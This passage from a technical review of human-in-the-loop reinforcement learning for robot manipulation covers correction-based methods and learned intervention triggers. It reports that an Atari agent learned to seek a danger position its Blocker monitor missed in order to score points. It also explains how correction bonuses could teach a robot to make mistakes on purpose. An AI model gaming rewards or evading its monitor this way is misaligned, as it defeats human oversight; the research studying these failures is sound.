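| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
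| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

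When the researchers ran the three shelf policies in sequence, the robot assembled the whole shelf in ten out of ten trials, compared with one out of ten for imitation.

During training, the intervention rate (the share of time steps under human control) fell to zero, whereas with HG-DAgger it didn't fall consistently. A falling rate alone is weak evidence of learning, because operators deliberately step in less as the robot improves, but the test trials without a person confirm that the robot had learned the tasks.

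To find out how much the corrections contributed, the researchers trained three of the policies without them, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of the three tasks. The whipping task used no corrections, since nobody could usefully take over during such a fast movement. Corrections therefore seem to matter most in precise tasks with many ways of getting stuck.

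Luo and colleagues also plotted where the gripper went while the robot learned to insert the memory card. The places it visited gradually formed a funnel, wide around the starting positions and narrow at the slot. The states in the funnel gained high Q-values and became what the researchers call critical states, in which a slightly different action has a very different value. They measured this by adding random noise to the action 100 times and calculating the variance of the resulting Q-values. With HG-DAgger, the funnel was less distinct and the visits were more scattered.

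On this account, demonstrations and corrections mark rough paths to the goal, and the robot learns by trial and error how to return to those paths from nearby. Some of the trained robots picked up an object again after a person forced the gripper open. However, the researchers did not vary the starting conditions much or test the robots in unstructured surroundings.

### Does a mistake inherit the value of its rescue?

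Suppose the correct turn takes our robot to the door in 50 steps, while the wrong turn leads to a corner from which only the person can free it. With a rescue, the wrong turn still gets the robot to the door in 70 steps. At a discount of 0.99, the correct turn is worth 0.61, and the wrong turn is worth 0.49 with a rescue and 0 without one. A critic whose estimates always assume a rescue still ranks the two turns correctly if its estimate for the correct turn is accurate. But if the robot has rarely completed the correct route and the critic estimates its value at only 0.2, the robot will choose the wrong turn and wait for help.

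An ordinary critic has some protection against this, because its target for the wrong turn depends on the action the robot's own policy would choose in the corner, not on what the person did there. In principle, the wrong turn gets the rescue's value only once the robot can carry out the rescue itself, and by then that value is correct. But a neural network tends to give similar actions similar values. If the critic's only training data from the corner are the person's successful escapes, it may overvalue the robot's failed attempts.

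In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error on five tasks with a real arm. From attempts that succeeded after a takeover, they picked out the stretches where the robot had been going wrong. On these stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return by between 0.02 and 0.11 on average, depending on the task. These figures probably understate how far the critic overestimated the robot's prospects alone, because the return used for comparison included the person's rescue, and the robot would probably have done worse without it.

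*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) applies a strict rule to attempts that include a takeover. Only the steps the robot takes after the person lets go receive credit for success or blame for failure. The person's steps serve as examples to imitate and as evidence of progress. The rule also keeps good corrections from being blamed when the robot later fails. The drawback is that 40 good steps before the mistake get no credit either.

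### Q-OIL: a bonus with two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real supervisors' corrections were often poor but still more useful than random exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, builds on this finding by giving the robot a small extra reward b for every step under the person's control. The bonus encourages the policy to try the corrected actions, but the policy can still abandon them if it finds better ones.

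The difficulty is to keep the bonus from spreading. Q-OIL does this with two critics, trained towards these targets:

Task critic: Q_task(s, a) → r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′), where b is 0 for the robot's own steps

The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt. The second line ends with Q_task, so the optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but not for later steps. Another term, with a weight of about 0.1, makes the policy imitate the corrections slightly.

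Suppose the bonus is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and the robot has not yet earned any task reward, so all the task values are zero. The robot makes a mistake, and the person takes over at the next step. If the policy has already learned to take the corrected action there, the targets are:

| Step | Single critic | Separate critics |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The mistake just before it | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

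With a single critic, the mistake is worth 0.45, while a sensible action that never leads to a correction is worth nothing, so the robot would learn to make the mistake on purpose. A longer takeover makes this worse. Ten corrected steps in a row are worth about 3.26 in total (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on), which gives the mistake a value of about 2.93, almost three times the reward for completing the task.

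Separate critics prevent only the designer's added bonus from raising the estimated value of the mistake that preceded the correction. If the correction is worth 0.8 in task reward and the policy can now carry it out, both designs still pass 0.72 of that reward back to the mistake.

Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the effect on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the robot got stuck, whereas with two critics the values rose steadily towards the goal and the robot reached it. On three simulated arm tasks, the full method worked about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version performed worse as the bonus grew. Their main experiments used a bonus of 0.025.

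They argue that the bonus fades by itself as the person steps in less. If the person has taken an action ten times in some situation and the robot has since taken it 90 times, the average bonus for that action there is a tenth of b. But the fading takes a lot of later experience, and it doesn't happen where the robot has settled on a different action. Training on a real arm lasted at most 10,000 steps and the replay buffer had room for a million, so every correction was still in use at the end.

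*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to penalties. Its method predicts the probability of a takeover and uses that prediction only to adjust the policy, never in the reward or the critic's target, because prediction errors there would spread through the values of all the earlier steps.

### Q-OIL's tests

The first tests used three simulated arm tasks and a programmed supervisor that followed the researchers' own progress model, with three random seeds and 100 test attempts per policy. Q-OIL reached higher success rates than the other methods with less practice. Its lead was largest when the programmed corrections came from a policy that completed the tasks only 42 to 58% of the time. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, did well with a perfect corrector.

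The researchers ranked six algorithms under four real supervisors, using 48 training runs of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, depending on the task. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something, but the quality of the corrections limited it. RLIF and HIL-SERL's approach failed to learn within the step limit.

One person supervised a real Franka arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The researchers tested the pen policy on 20 positions and the other two in ten trials each. They report almost 30% less human effort and success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, though a 10-point difference in ten trials is a single success.

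The last experiment used a two-armed robot with a pre-trained VLA model. As in Res-HIL, the model stayed frozen and training changed only a residual policy. One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, and the other was to pick up a test tube of coffee beans and pour at least half of them into a beaker. The comparison method also learned from the task reward and imitated the corrections, but had no bonus.

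| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Test trials per method | Training time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack | 50% | 0% | 30 | 18.1% with the bonus, 25.2% without |
| Pouring coffee beans | 70% | 30% | 10 | 10.7% with the bonus, 23.8% without |

Both methods learned the first part of each task, such as picking up the bottle. The bonus helped with the harder second part, such as stretching the pocket open. The gap between 15 successes out of 30 and none is far larger than chance would produce between two equally good policies. Seven out of ten against three is less conclusive, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The researchers also describe only one training run per method, so some of the difference could come from random variation between runs.

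### Why HIL-SERL scores 100% in one study and fails in another

Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the poor results of HIL-SERL's approach in their tests to limited practice and imperfect corrections. HIL-SERL puts corrections in the replay buffer and relies on the critic to learn which were useful. The critic can't learn this until the robot has collected enough rewards and their value has propagated back to earlier steps. Q-OIL's bonus and imitation term, in contrast, affect the policy immediately.

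The amount of practice probably differed greatly. Luo and colleagues' figures for the reward examples imply about 12 recorded steps per second, so an hour of HIL-SERL training would contain up to 43,000 steps, depending on how much time went to resets. The runs on the Franka arm stopped at 10,000. The comparison methods began to succeed on one of the real tasks when Teegavarapu and colleagues gave them extra steps.

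Another clue comes from their recordings of eight supervisors during robot training with HIL-SERL's approach. Those runs averaged only about 8,000 steps, yet the final policies succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Every attempt began from the same position, whereas the starting position varied in the later comparison, where the approach failed. A small number of training steps may be enough for one starting position but not for many.

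The people running HIL-SERL also differed. Its developers ran their own experiments and presumably followed their own advice to keep corrections short and specific. They may also have tuned the cameras, controllers and reward classifiers more carefully than someone running the system only as a comparison.

Short training time can't explain every poor result. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL trained for 23 to 143 minutes, about as long as in the original study, but averaged 58% success and reached 10% on the hardest assembly task. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, report that HIL-SERL's success rate was 98% for pressing a bell, 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. HIL-SERL also failed on Iavorskaia and colleagues' cable tasks. All of these studies introduced a competing method, so they probably understate what HIL-SERL can do. Still, their results show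 that its perfect scores don't automatically carry over to other tasks and laboratories.

### Comparing the correction with the action it replaced

When a person takes over, the learner can compare the person's action with the one the robot would have taken in the same state. Three methods use this comparison to address credit assignment.

PVP4Real, the method for mobile robots without any task reward, assigns values to the two actions directly. Peng and colleagues train the critic to minimise

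(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + 1)²

during takeovers, so the person's action moves towards 1 and the rejected action towards −1. These are called proxy values because they stand in for a reward. Everywhere else the critic follows its usual rule with the reward left out, moving Q(s, a) towards γQ(s′, a′). This spreads the proxy values to states where nobody intervened. The policy then seeks high values and also imitates the person.

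PVP4Real's proxy values spread backward to earlier steps, which Q-OIL's second critic prevents. With a discount of 0.9, a robot step that leads to a takeover gets a target of 0.9 if the policy would now choose the person's action next. Only actions that the person overrode get a negative value. PVP4Real should therefore work best when the person blocks a mistake before it happens. If the person repairs the damage afterward, the critic may give the mistake a positive value because it led to the repair.

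In a driving simulator, PVP4Real completed more drives than EIL with less intervention from a programmed expert, across eight random seeds. Peng and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch to avoid collisions or follow a person, and report that training finished within 15 minutes.

Liu and colleagues built their method, PACT, on top of HIL-SERL to correct the overestimated values they had measured. They first train a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, on the assumption that progress is steady. After each rescued attempt, they look for a point where the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The stretch from there until progress resumes, or until the takeover, counts as the mistake. They then calculate how far the critic favours the wrong action at the takeover:

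A = max( Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0 )

and subtract part of A from the critic's targets along the mistaken stretch. Suppose the critic values the robot's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.4, so A is 0.2. The target falls by the full 0.2 at the end of the stretch, by 0.045 in the middle and by 0.01 at the start, where blame is least certain. Once the critic ranks the person's action higher, A is zero and nothing changes, even if the critic still overvalues the steps before. PACT also pushes the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

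| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% |
| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% |
| Picking out a toy banana | 67% | 95% |
| Moving a toy aubergine to a plate | 55% | 70% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% |

The average intervention rate fell from 47% to 32%. In the block task, after 30 minutes of training, success was 90% with the full method, 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the push on the policy. The corrected critic now underestimated the return by 0.04 to 0.15, and in four of the five tasks its error was larger than HIL-SERL's. Since that return included human help, a low estimate may be closer to what the robot could do alone. PACT's progress estimate is weaker, because a robot that has to back out of a slot and try again may appear to lose progress even though it is acting correctly.

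OHP-RL leaves the critic alone and changes only how strongly the person's preference affects the policy in each state. Mo and colleagues train a gate β(s) between 0 and 1. In states where the person intervened, its target is

β = σ( Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_robot) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5. In other states the target is zero. The gate multiplies a term that pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from the rejected one. If the person's action is better by 0.5, the target is 0.62. If the robot's current action is better by 0.5, it is 0.38.

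The gate is meant to remove the pull on the robot once it performs as well as the person. But with task values between 0 and 1, the target can only vary between 0.27 and 0.73, so this formula alone never removes the pull. The pull weakens further only if the robot returns to similar states without an intervention. The table gives success rates without human help. SILRI also combines reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections. PVP, adapted for these tasks, is the forerunner of PVP4Real.

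| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | PVP | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues don't state the number of test trials, and the difference between SILRI and OHP-RL on the sandbag could easily be chance. The difference was clearer in a second test, where the operator moved the arm away from danger but no longer towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A robot can evidently learn from a correction that makes no progress towards the goal, provided it doesn't copy the correction too closely.

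### Clumsy corrections on a humanoid robot

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than steering a robot arm with a mouse. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's body and hands with their own movements. Before taking over, the operator must match the robot's current pose. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to adjust. An algorithm that copies everything the operator does will learn this hesitation too.

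ROVE therefore divides each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the actual recovery. It gives every step a reward of −1 and applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation, as if the attempt had failed there. If the operator then needs 60 more steps to finish, the state just after the penalty has a value of about −60, and the state just before it has a value of about −560. The penalty keeps the robot's mistake from getting a high value just because the operator rescued the attempt.

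The critic also has to learn from recordings of very uneven quality. Suppose half the recorded continuations from some state are worth −40 and the other half −200. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −120. ROVE uses expectile regression, which gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than below it. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much, the estimate becomes −56, which is close to what a good operator would achieve. The critic also learns from videos of people doing the task, since it needs only states and not robot actions. ROVE then labels the 30% of recorded action sequences with the greatest advantage as good and the rest as bad, and the robot acts with its policy conditioned on the "good" label.

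Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of data, did worse than the robot's policy before any corrections, and the robot often moved hesitantly under it. Where the penalty is placed may also matter. With other settings equal, the success rate at the whiteboard was 65% when the penalty came after the adaptation and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover, though this is a difference of only three successes in 20 trials.

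Physical Intelligence applied a related method to its VLA model π\*0.6 in 2025. *ROVE* describes it as using a critic to estimate which actions improved the robot's prospects and training the model to produce such actions. The version tested against ROVE treated everything the operator did after the adaptation as good, regardless of the critic's estimate, and had a lower average success rate. That version ran on ROVE's humanoid with ROVE's reward labels, so the result is evidence about the labelling and the critic more than about π\*0.6 itself.

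### Doing better than the supervisor

Training a robot only to imitate doesn't reward it for improving on the person. HIL-SERL does, because its reward doesn't depend on who found the solution, and discounting makes quicker solutions worth more. Luo and colleagues describe its speed as superhuman, but they compare its average of 5.4 seconds per attempt with 9.6 seconds for imitation policies, which may well be slower than the people they learned from.

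Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 recorded human corrections with what the fully trained robot would have done in the same states, and found that the robot's actions had higher value. The robots and the people completed the tasks about equally often, so the robots' advantage was speed. The measure somewhat favours the robots, because the values came from a reference policy that had also learned by reinforcement. These robots had trained with HIL-SERL's approach, so the finding doesn't depend on Q-OIL's bonus. The bonus speeds up learning, and its gradual decline is meant to let the robot outperform the person later.

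PVP4Real has no mechanism for learning to outperform the human supervisor. Peng and colleagues assume that the person's actions are optimal, and without a task reward the critic can't be used to identify better ones. The robot might turn out steadier than its supervisor, but the training isn't designed to achieve that.

PACT and OHP-RL keep the task reward, so their robots can in principle outperform the person, although both methods also pull the policy towards the person's actions. Neither study compares the finished robot with a human operator. OHP-RL does show that the reward contributes to the robot's performance. When Mo and colleagues trained the policy on preferences alone, without reinforcement learning, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%.

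ROVE and the π\*0.6 recipe select from recorded behaviour. ROVE's policy beat one that copied all the demonstrations equally, so it did better than an average of its operators. It could also beat each operator by combining their strengths. If one is quick at picking up the eraser and another at wiping, the critic can assign high values to both halves, even though no single recording contains both. The version of the π\*0.6 recipe tested against ROVE treats every correction as good, which makes this harder because the robot learns an operator's slow recoveries along with the fast ones.

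## Models that predict or replace the human's interventions

Most of the methods so far need a person to watch the robot, often for hours. Each intervention is also an example of when that person decides to step in, so a model might learn to predict those decisions and monitor the robot after the person has left. Early examples from 2017 and 2018 are a classifier of dangerous actions and a threshold on the robot's uncertainty. Two of the three systems from 2026 described here detect a lack of progress instead, and learn little or nothing from when people intervene.

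### A classifier that blocks catastrophic actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play Atari games while a person checked each action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to predict, from the screen image and the proposed action, whether the person would block that action. After about 4.5 hours, the Blocker replaced the person for the rest of training.

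Losing an Atari game causes no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the person supervising had to recognise danger but didn't have to play well. A robot can be rolling too fast to stop before it hits a table, so the person supervising it would have to intervene earlier.

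The Blocker blocked an action when its score exceeded a threshold. A low threshold misses few catastrophes but also blocks many harmless actions, so the researchers' procedure is to start low and raise it until the program can learn the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the program then played well with no catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

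An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. Dying at the right moment makes the program repeat part of the first level, where it scores more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this position because it looked unlike the others. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

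The program still needed the Blocker after it had learned the game. When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the program never stopped causing them. In Pong, a trained program still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, because continued training was eroding what it had learned about avoiding them. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers stopped training, and to zero when the program also always chose its most probable action.

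The researchers estimate the cost in human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophic actions took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Examples of danger are therefore quickest to collect while the policy is still bad, though the dangers it meets after it improves may be quite different.

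### A threshold on the robot's own doubt

HG-DAgger's takeovers also give a measure of risk. Kelly and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks as the driving policy and defined its doubt as

d = ‖ variances of the networks' outputs ‖

Doubt is high when the networks disagree, which usually means that the training data contain few similar situations. The researchers recorded the doubt at every takeover and set the threshold τ to the average of the last quarter of these values, because those takeovers involved policies most like the final one. States with a doubt of at most τ make up the estimated permitted set.

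In simulation, the trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started inside this set and 7.5 when it started outside. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started inside and 12.1 times when it started outside. Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, τ was close to the best threshold for telling free space from occupied space.

An average is less suitable as the threshold for an alarm. If the doubts recorded at four takeovers were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, their average τ would be 0.4, and the alarm would have missed the first two takeovers. Doubt can also be high in a place that is unfamiliar but harmless, such as the recess behind the sofa.

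Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching to a more cautious controller for future work. Goecks and colleagues describe an early system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv that used a classifier, trained with human help, to detect unsafe states and switch control to a policy learned from demonstrations.

### UniIntervene: detecting stalled progress

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that people who supervise systems such as HIL-SERL spend most of their effort on robots that are safe but making no progress. UniIntervene is meant to take over these cases from the supervisors.

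It first learns a value function from recorded attempts. In a successful attempt of T steps, step t gets the label t/(T − 1), so the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. Software then scans the estimated values for declines, plateaus and sudden drops, and marks these as the moments when an intervention was due. The trigger learns from these marks rather than from the moments when people took over.

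The decision rule adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of 0.005 per step:

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − gain in value i steps ago), for i = 0, …, 7

V is the current value. A network estimates R from the last few values and a prediction of what the camera will show next. The robot loses control when the estimate reaches zero.

If our robot stands still in the recess with V = 0.3, R is about 0.02 and the alarm goes off. If it crosses the room in 50 steps, gaining 0.02 per step, R is about −0.06 and it keeps control. But on a 250-step route, steady progress is only 0.004 per step, and the formula would classify the entire crossing as a stall. The required rate therefore has to suit the length of the task.

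For recovery, UniIntervene stores 120 to 240 stretches per task in which the value rose sharply. It finds the stretch whose beginning most resembles the current situation and uses the end of that stretch as the goal. A second policy, trained to imitate these stretches, then produces eight actions towards that goal.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm in five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The table gives averages over the tasks.

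| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations | 54% | – |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction and recovery | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The paper reports 8.6% higher success and 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL. These are relative figures; in percentage points, success was 7 points higher and human control 19.7 points lower. With 20 test attempts on each of the five tasks, the success rates amount to 88 and 81 successes out of 100, a gap that chance could easily produce. The reduction in human control is more convincing because it appeared in all five tasks and the figures cover three training runs.

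Success depended on the recovery as well as the trigger. On two tasks, when the recovery did not aim for a particular goal from memory, the trigger was just as accurate but success fell from 95% to 85%, though that is a difference of only four attempts in 40.

### UniIntervene++: learning when to hand control back

UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy stay the same while the robot improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replace them with a scheduler that learns during training which of three controllers to use:

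- The robot's own policy.
- Trajectory correction, which steers the gripper to a reachable point on a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, which carries out a programmed sequence of movements and gripper commands, using estimates of where the objects are.

Each controller runs for a limited time before the scheduler chooses again. The scheduler learns a Q-value for each choice from the following reward:

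task reward − cost of calling for assistance − cost of a long run

The scheduler picks the available controller with the highest Q-value. For example, if the robot's own policy would succeed 40% of the time, CodePolicy would succeed 80% of the time, and the penalty for assistance is 0.1, their Q-values are 0.4 and 0.7, leaving aside discounting and duration. CodePolicy therefore gets control until the robot's own policy succeeds more than 70% of the time. The scheduler doesn't need information about when a person would have intervened.

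Lin and colleagues make the policy run unaided from time to time, because a scheduler that always called for assistance could not detect that the policy had improved. The policy passes this test if it completes the task or advances far enough along the demonstrated path without straying. The unaided periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after the policy strays or has a safety failure. As with a support set, a robot may fail the test for taking a good shortcut that leaves the expert's path.

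The researchers used five tasks on the same model of arm, with 60 test attempts per task. AutoSERL, one of the comparison methods, guides the robot with a single demonstration.

| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Success was 6 points higher than with the best earlier methods. Human control was 13.5 points lower than with AutoSERL, which the paper also reports as a 94.6% relative reduction. UniIntervene again needed much less human control than HIL-SERL but this time was no more successful. In the whiteboard task, HIL-SERL's operators controlled the arm for 30.5% of the steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second, so these rates depend heavily on the operator or the setup.

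With UniIntervene++, automated or human assistance still covered 56% of the training steps, although software had mostly replaced the person. But in a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The assistance mattered more than the scheduler's timing. In tests on two tasks, the robot learned neither without CodePolicy. With a random choice among the three controllers, it succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 88% and 85% with the learned scheduler. The figures for human control exclude the work of preparing CodePolicy for each task.

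### WHIRL: predicting takeovers in order to avoid them

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* presents WHIRL, which learns from when the operator takes over but never interrupts the robot. It trains the policy to avoid states where the operator would probably take over. The robot is an arm with a 16-joint hand, and the operator takes control by pressing a pedal.

WHIRL's world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, estimates the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the operator will be in control at the next step. The pedal supplies the labels for the last of these. Alongside the critic's estimate, the policy then tries to raise

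J = r̂ − d̂ − 0.4 p̂ − u

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the probability that the attempt ends, p̂ the probability that the operator is in control, and u the disagreement among five versions of the model. If two grasps differ only in p̂, the one with p̂ = 0.6 scores 0.2 lower than the one with p̂ = 0.1. The operator still has to carry out any recovery. Because the pedal stays active throughout a takeover, the model may also learn to avoid the safe states at the end of a recovery.

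The researchers compared WHIRL with imitation, with reinforcement learning without takeovers, and with a version with takeovers but no world model. They ran 30 test attempts for each of three picking tasks and 20 for each of two drawer tasks. WHIRL's success rates were 17 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the version without the world model. In the longest task, which involved opening a drawer, putting an object in and closing it, successes rose from 12 to 17 out of 20.

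The paper also reports up to 84% less human control. This is a relative figure from one task, pulling a drawer open, where the operator's share of the steps at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. In the picking tasks, both versions eventually needed no help, but WHIRL reached that point sooner. It took longer when the researchers stopped the policy from using p̂.

A single operator supervised one training run per task and method, and knew which method was running. They took over only when the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace or had lost its grip on the object. WHIRL learned that operator's rule for when to take over, so the researchers warn that it may need recalibrating for someone more or less cautious.

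### Low value and danger

A robot that is stuck but safe needs a different kind of alarm from one that is making good progress on its task but is about to collide with something. The table shows how each model would probably respond if trained for our cluttered room.

| Model | Robot stuck in the recess | Robot rolling fast towards the table |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | No alarm, since nothing is about to break | Blocks the action if it has learned from similar approaches |
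| HG-DAgger's threshold | Alarm if the recess is unfamiliar | Alarm only if the networks disagree |
| UniIntervene | Alarm after several steps without progress | No alarm while the estimated value is rising |
| UniIntervene++ | Calls for assistance once it has learned that this pays | No separate check for danger |
| WHIRL | No penalty if the operator tolerates stalls | Penalty if the operator has taken over in similar states |

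If the table is directly between the robot and the door, the robot's estimated value may rise with every step toward the door. UniIntervene's score R then stays negative until the collision, unless the value function has learned from recorded failures to predict it. A more sensitive trigger would mostly interrupt slow robots. The recovery could even make things worse if the goal it retrieves is on the far side of the table.

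A danger detector has the opposite weakness. Both the Blocker and a classifier of recoverable states would leave the robot in the recess indefinitely.

### Why most alarms can be false

Danger is also harder to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. This means that it catches 95% of unsafe steps and correctly ignores 98% of safe ones. In 100,000 steps it would produce the following results:

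| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe steps | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 safe steps | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are correct. At ten steps per second, the detector would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. For half the alarms to be correct, it would have to raise false alarms on only about one in 1,000 safe steps, instead of one in 50.

The same detector's alarms become less reliable as the robot improves. With the rates from Pong, about 22% of alarms would be correct early on, when one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, but only about 0.05% would be correct later, when the rate was one in 100,000. Real alarms cluster because a danger usually lasts several steps, so counting incidents rather than observations would give somewhat different figures.

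Stalls are much more common. If one step in five is unproductive, 92% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A false alarm also does little harm when it only leads to a short detour, whereas a detector that blocks too many safe actions can prevent the robot from learning the task. Deng and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.88 for their trigger on two tasks. This score combines precision and recall, but it doesn't show how often the trigger would interrupt a robot that was doing well. They calculated it against labels their software had generated, so it doesn't measure agreement with people.

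### Missed cases and the human override

Even though there are only five missed steps in the example, they could all involve the same kind of danger, because a detector that overlooks a danger once will probably overlook it every time. The Road Runner program learned to seek out a danger its detector missed, because dying there earned it more points. A robot whose reward doesn't increase after an accident has no such incentive, but it can still reach unfamiliar states as its policy changes.

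Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the program's behaviour changes, or calling the person only when the program approaches a region it hasn't visited before. The second option requires a detector of new regions that never misses a new kind of catastrophe, which is as hard as the original problem.

UniIntervene can also fail if its value function estimates progress incorrectly or its memory contains no similar failure. Deng and colleagues therefore keep a person available for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar situations that the recovery policy can't resolve. Lin and colleagues likewise leave the human override outside the scheduler's control. They report that people used it mainly early in training, when the policy was most likely to enter unsafe states. In WHIRL's final tests, the researchers disabled the pedal but kept the operator beside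 an emergency stop.

A low rate of human control doesn't show how long someone has to watch the robot. UniIntervene++ took 131 minutes to learn the ring task, and the operator controlled the arm for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. The override protects the robot only if someone is paying attention when it is needed.
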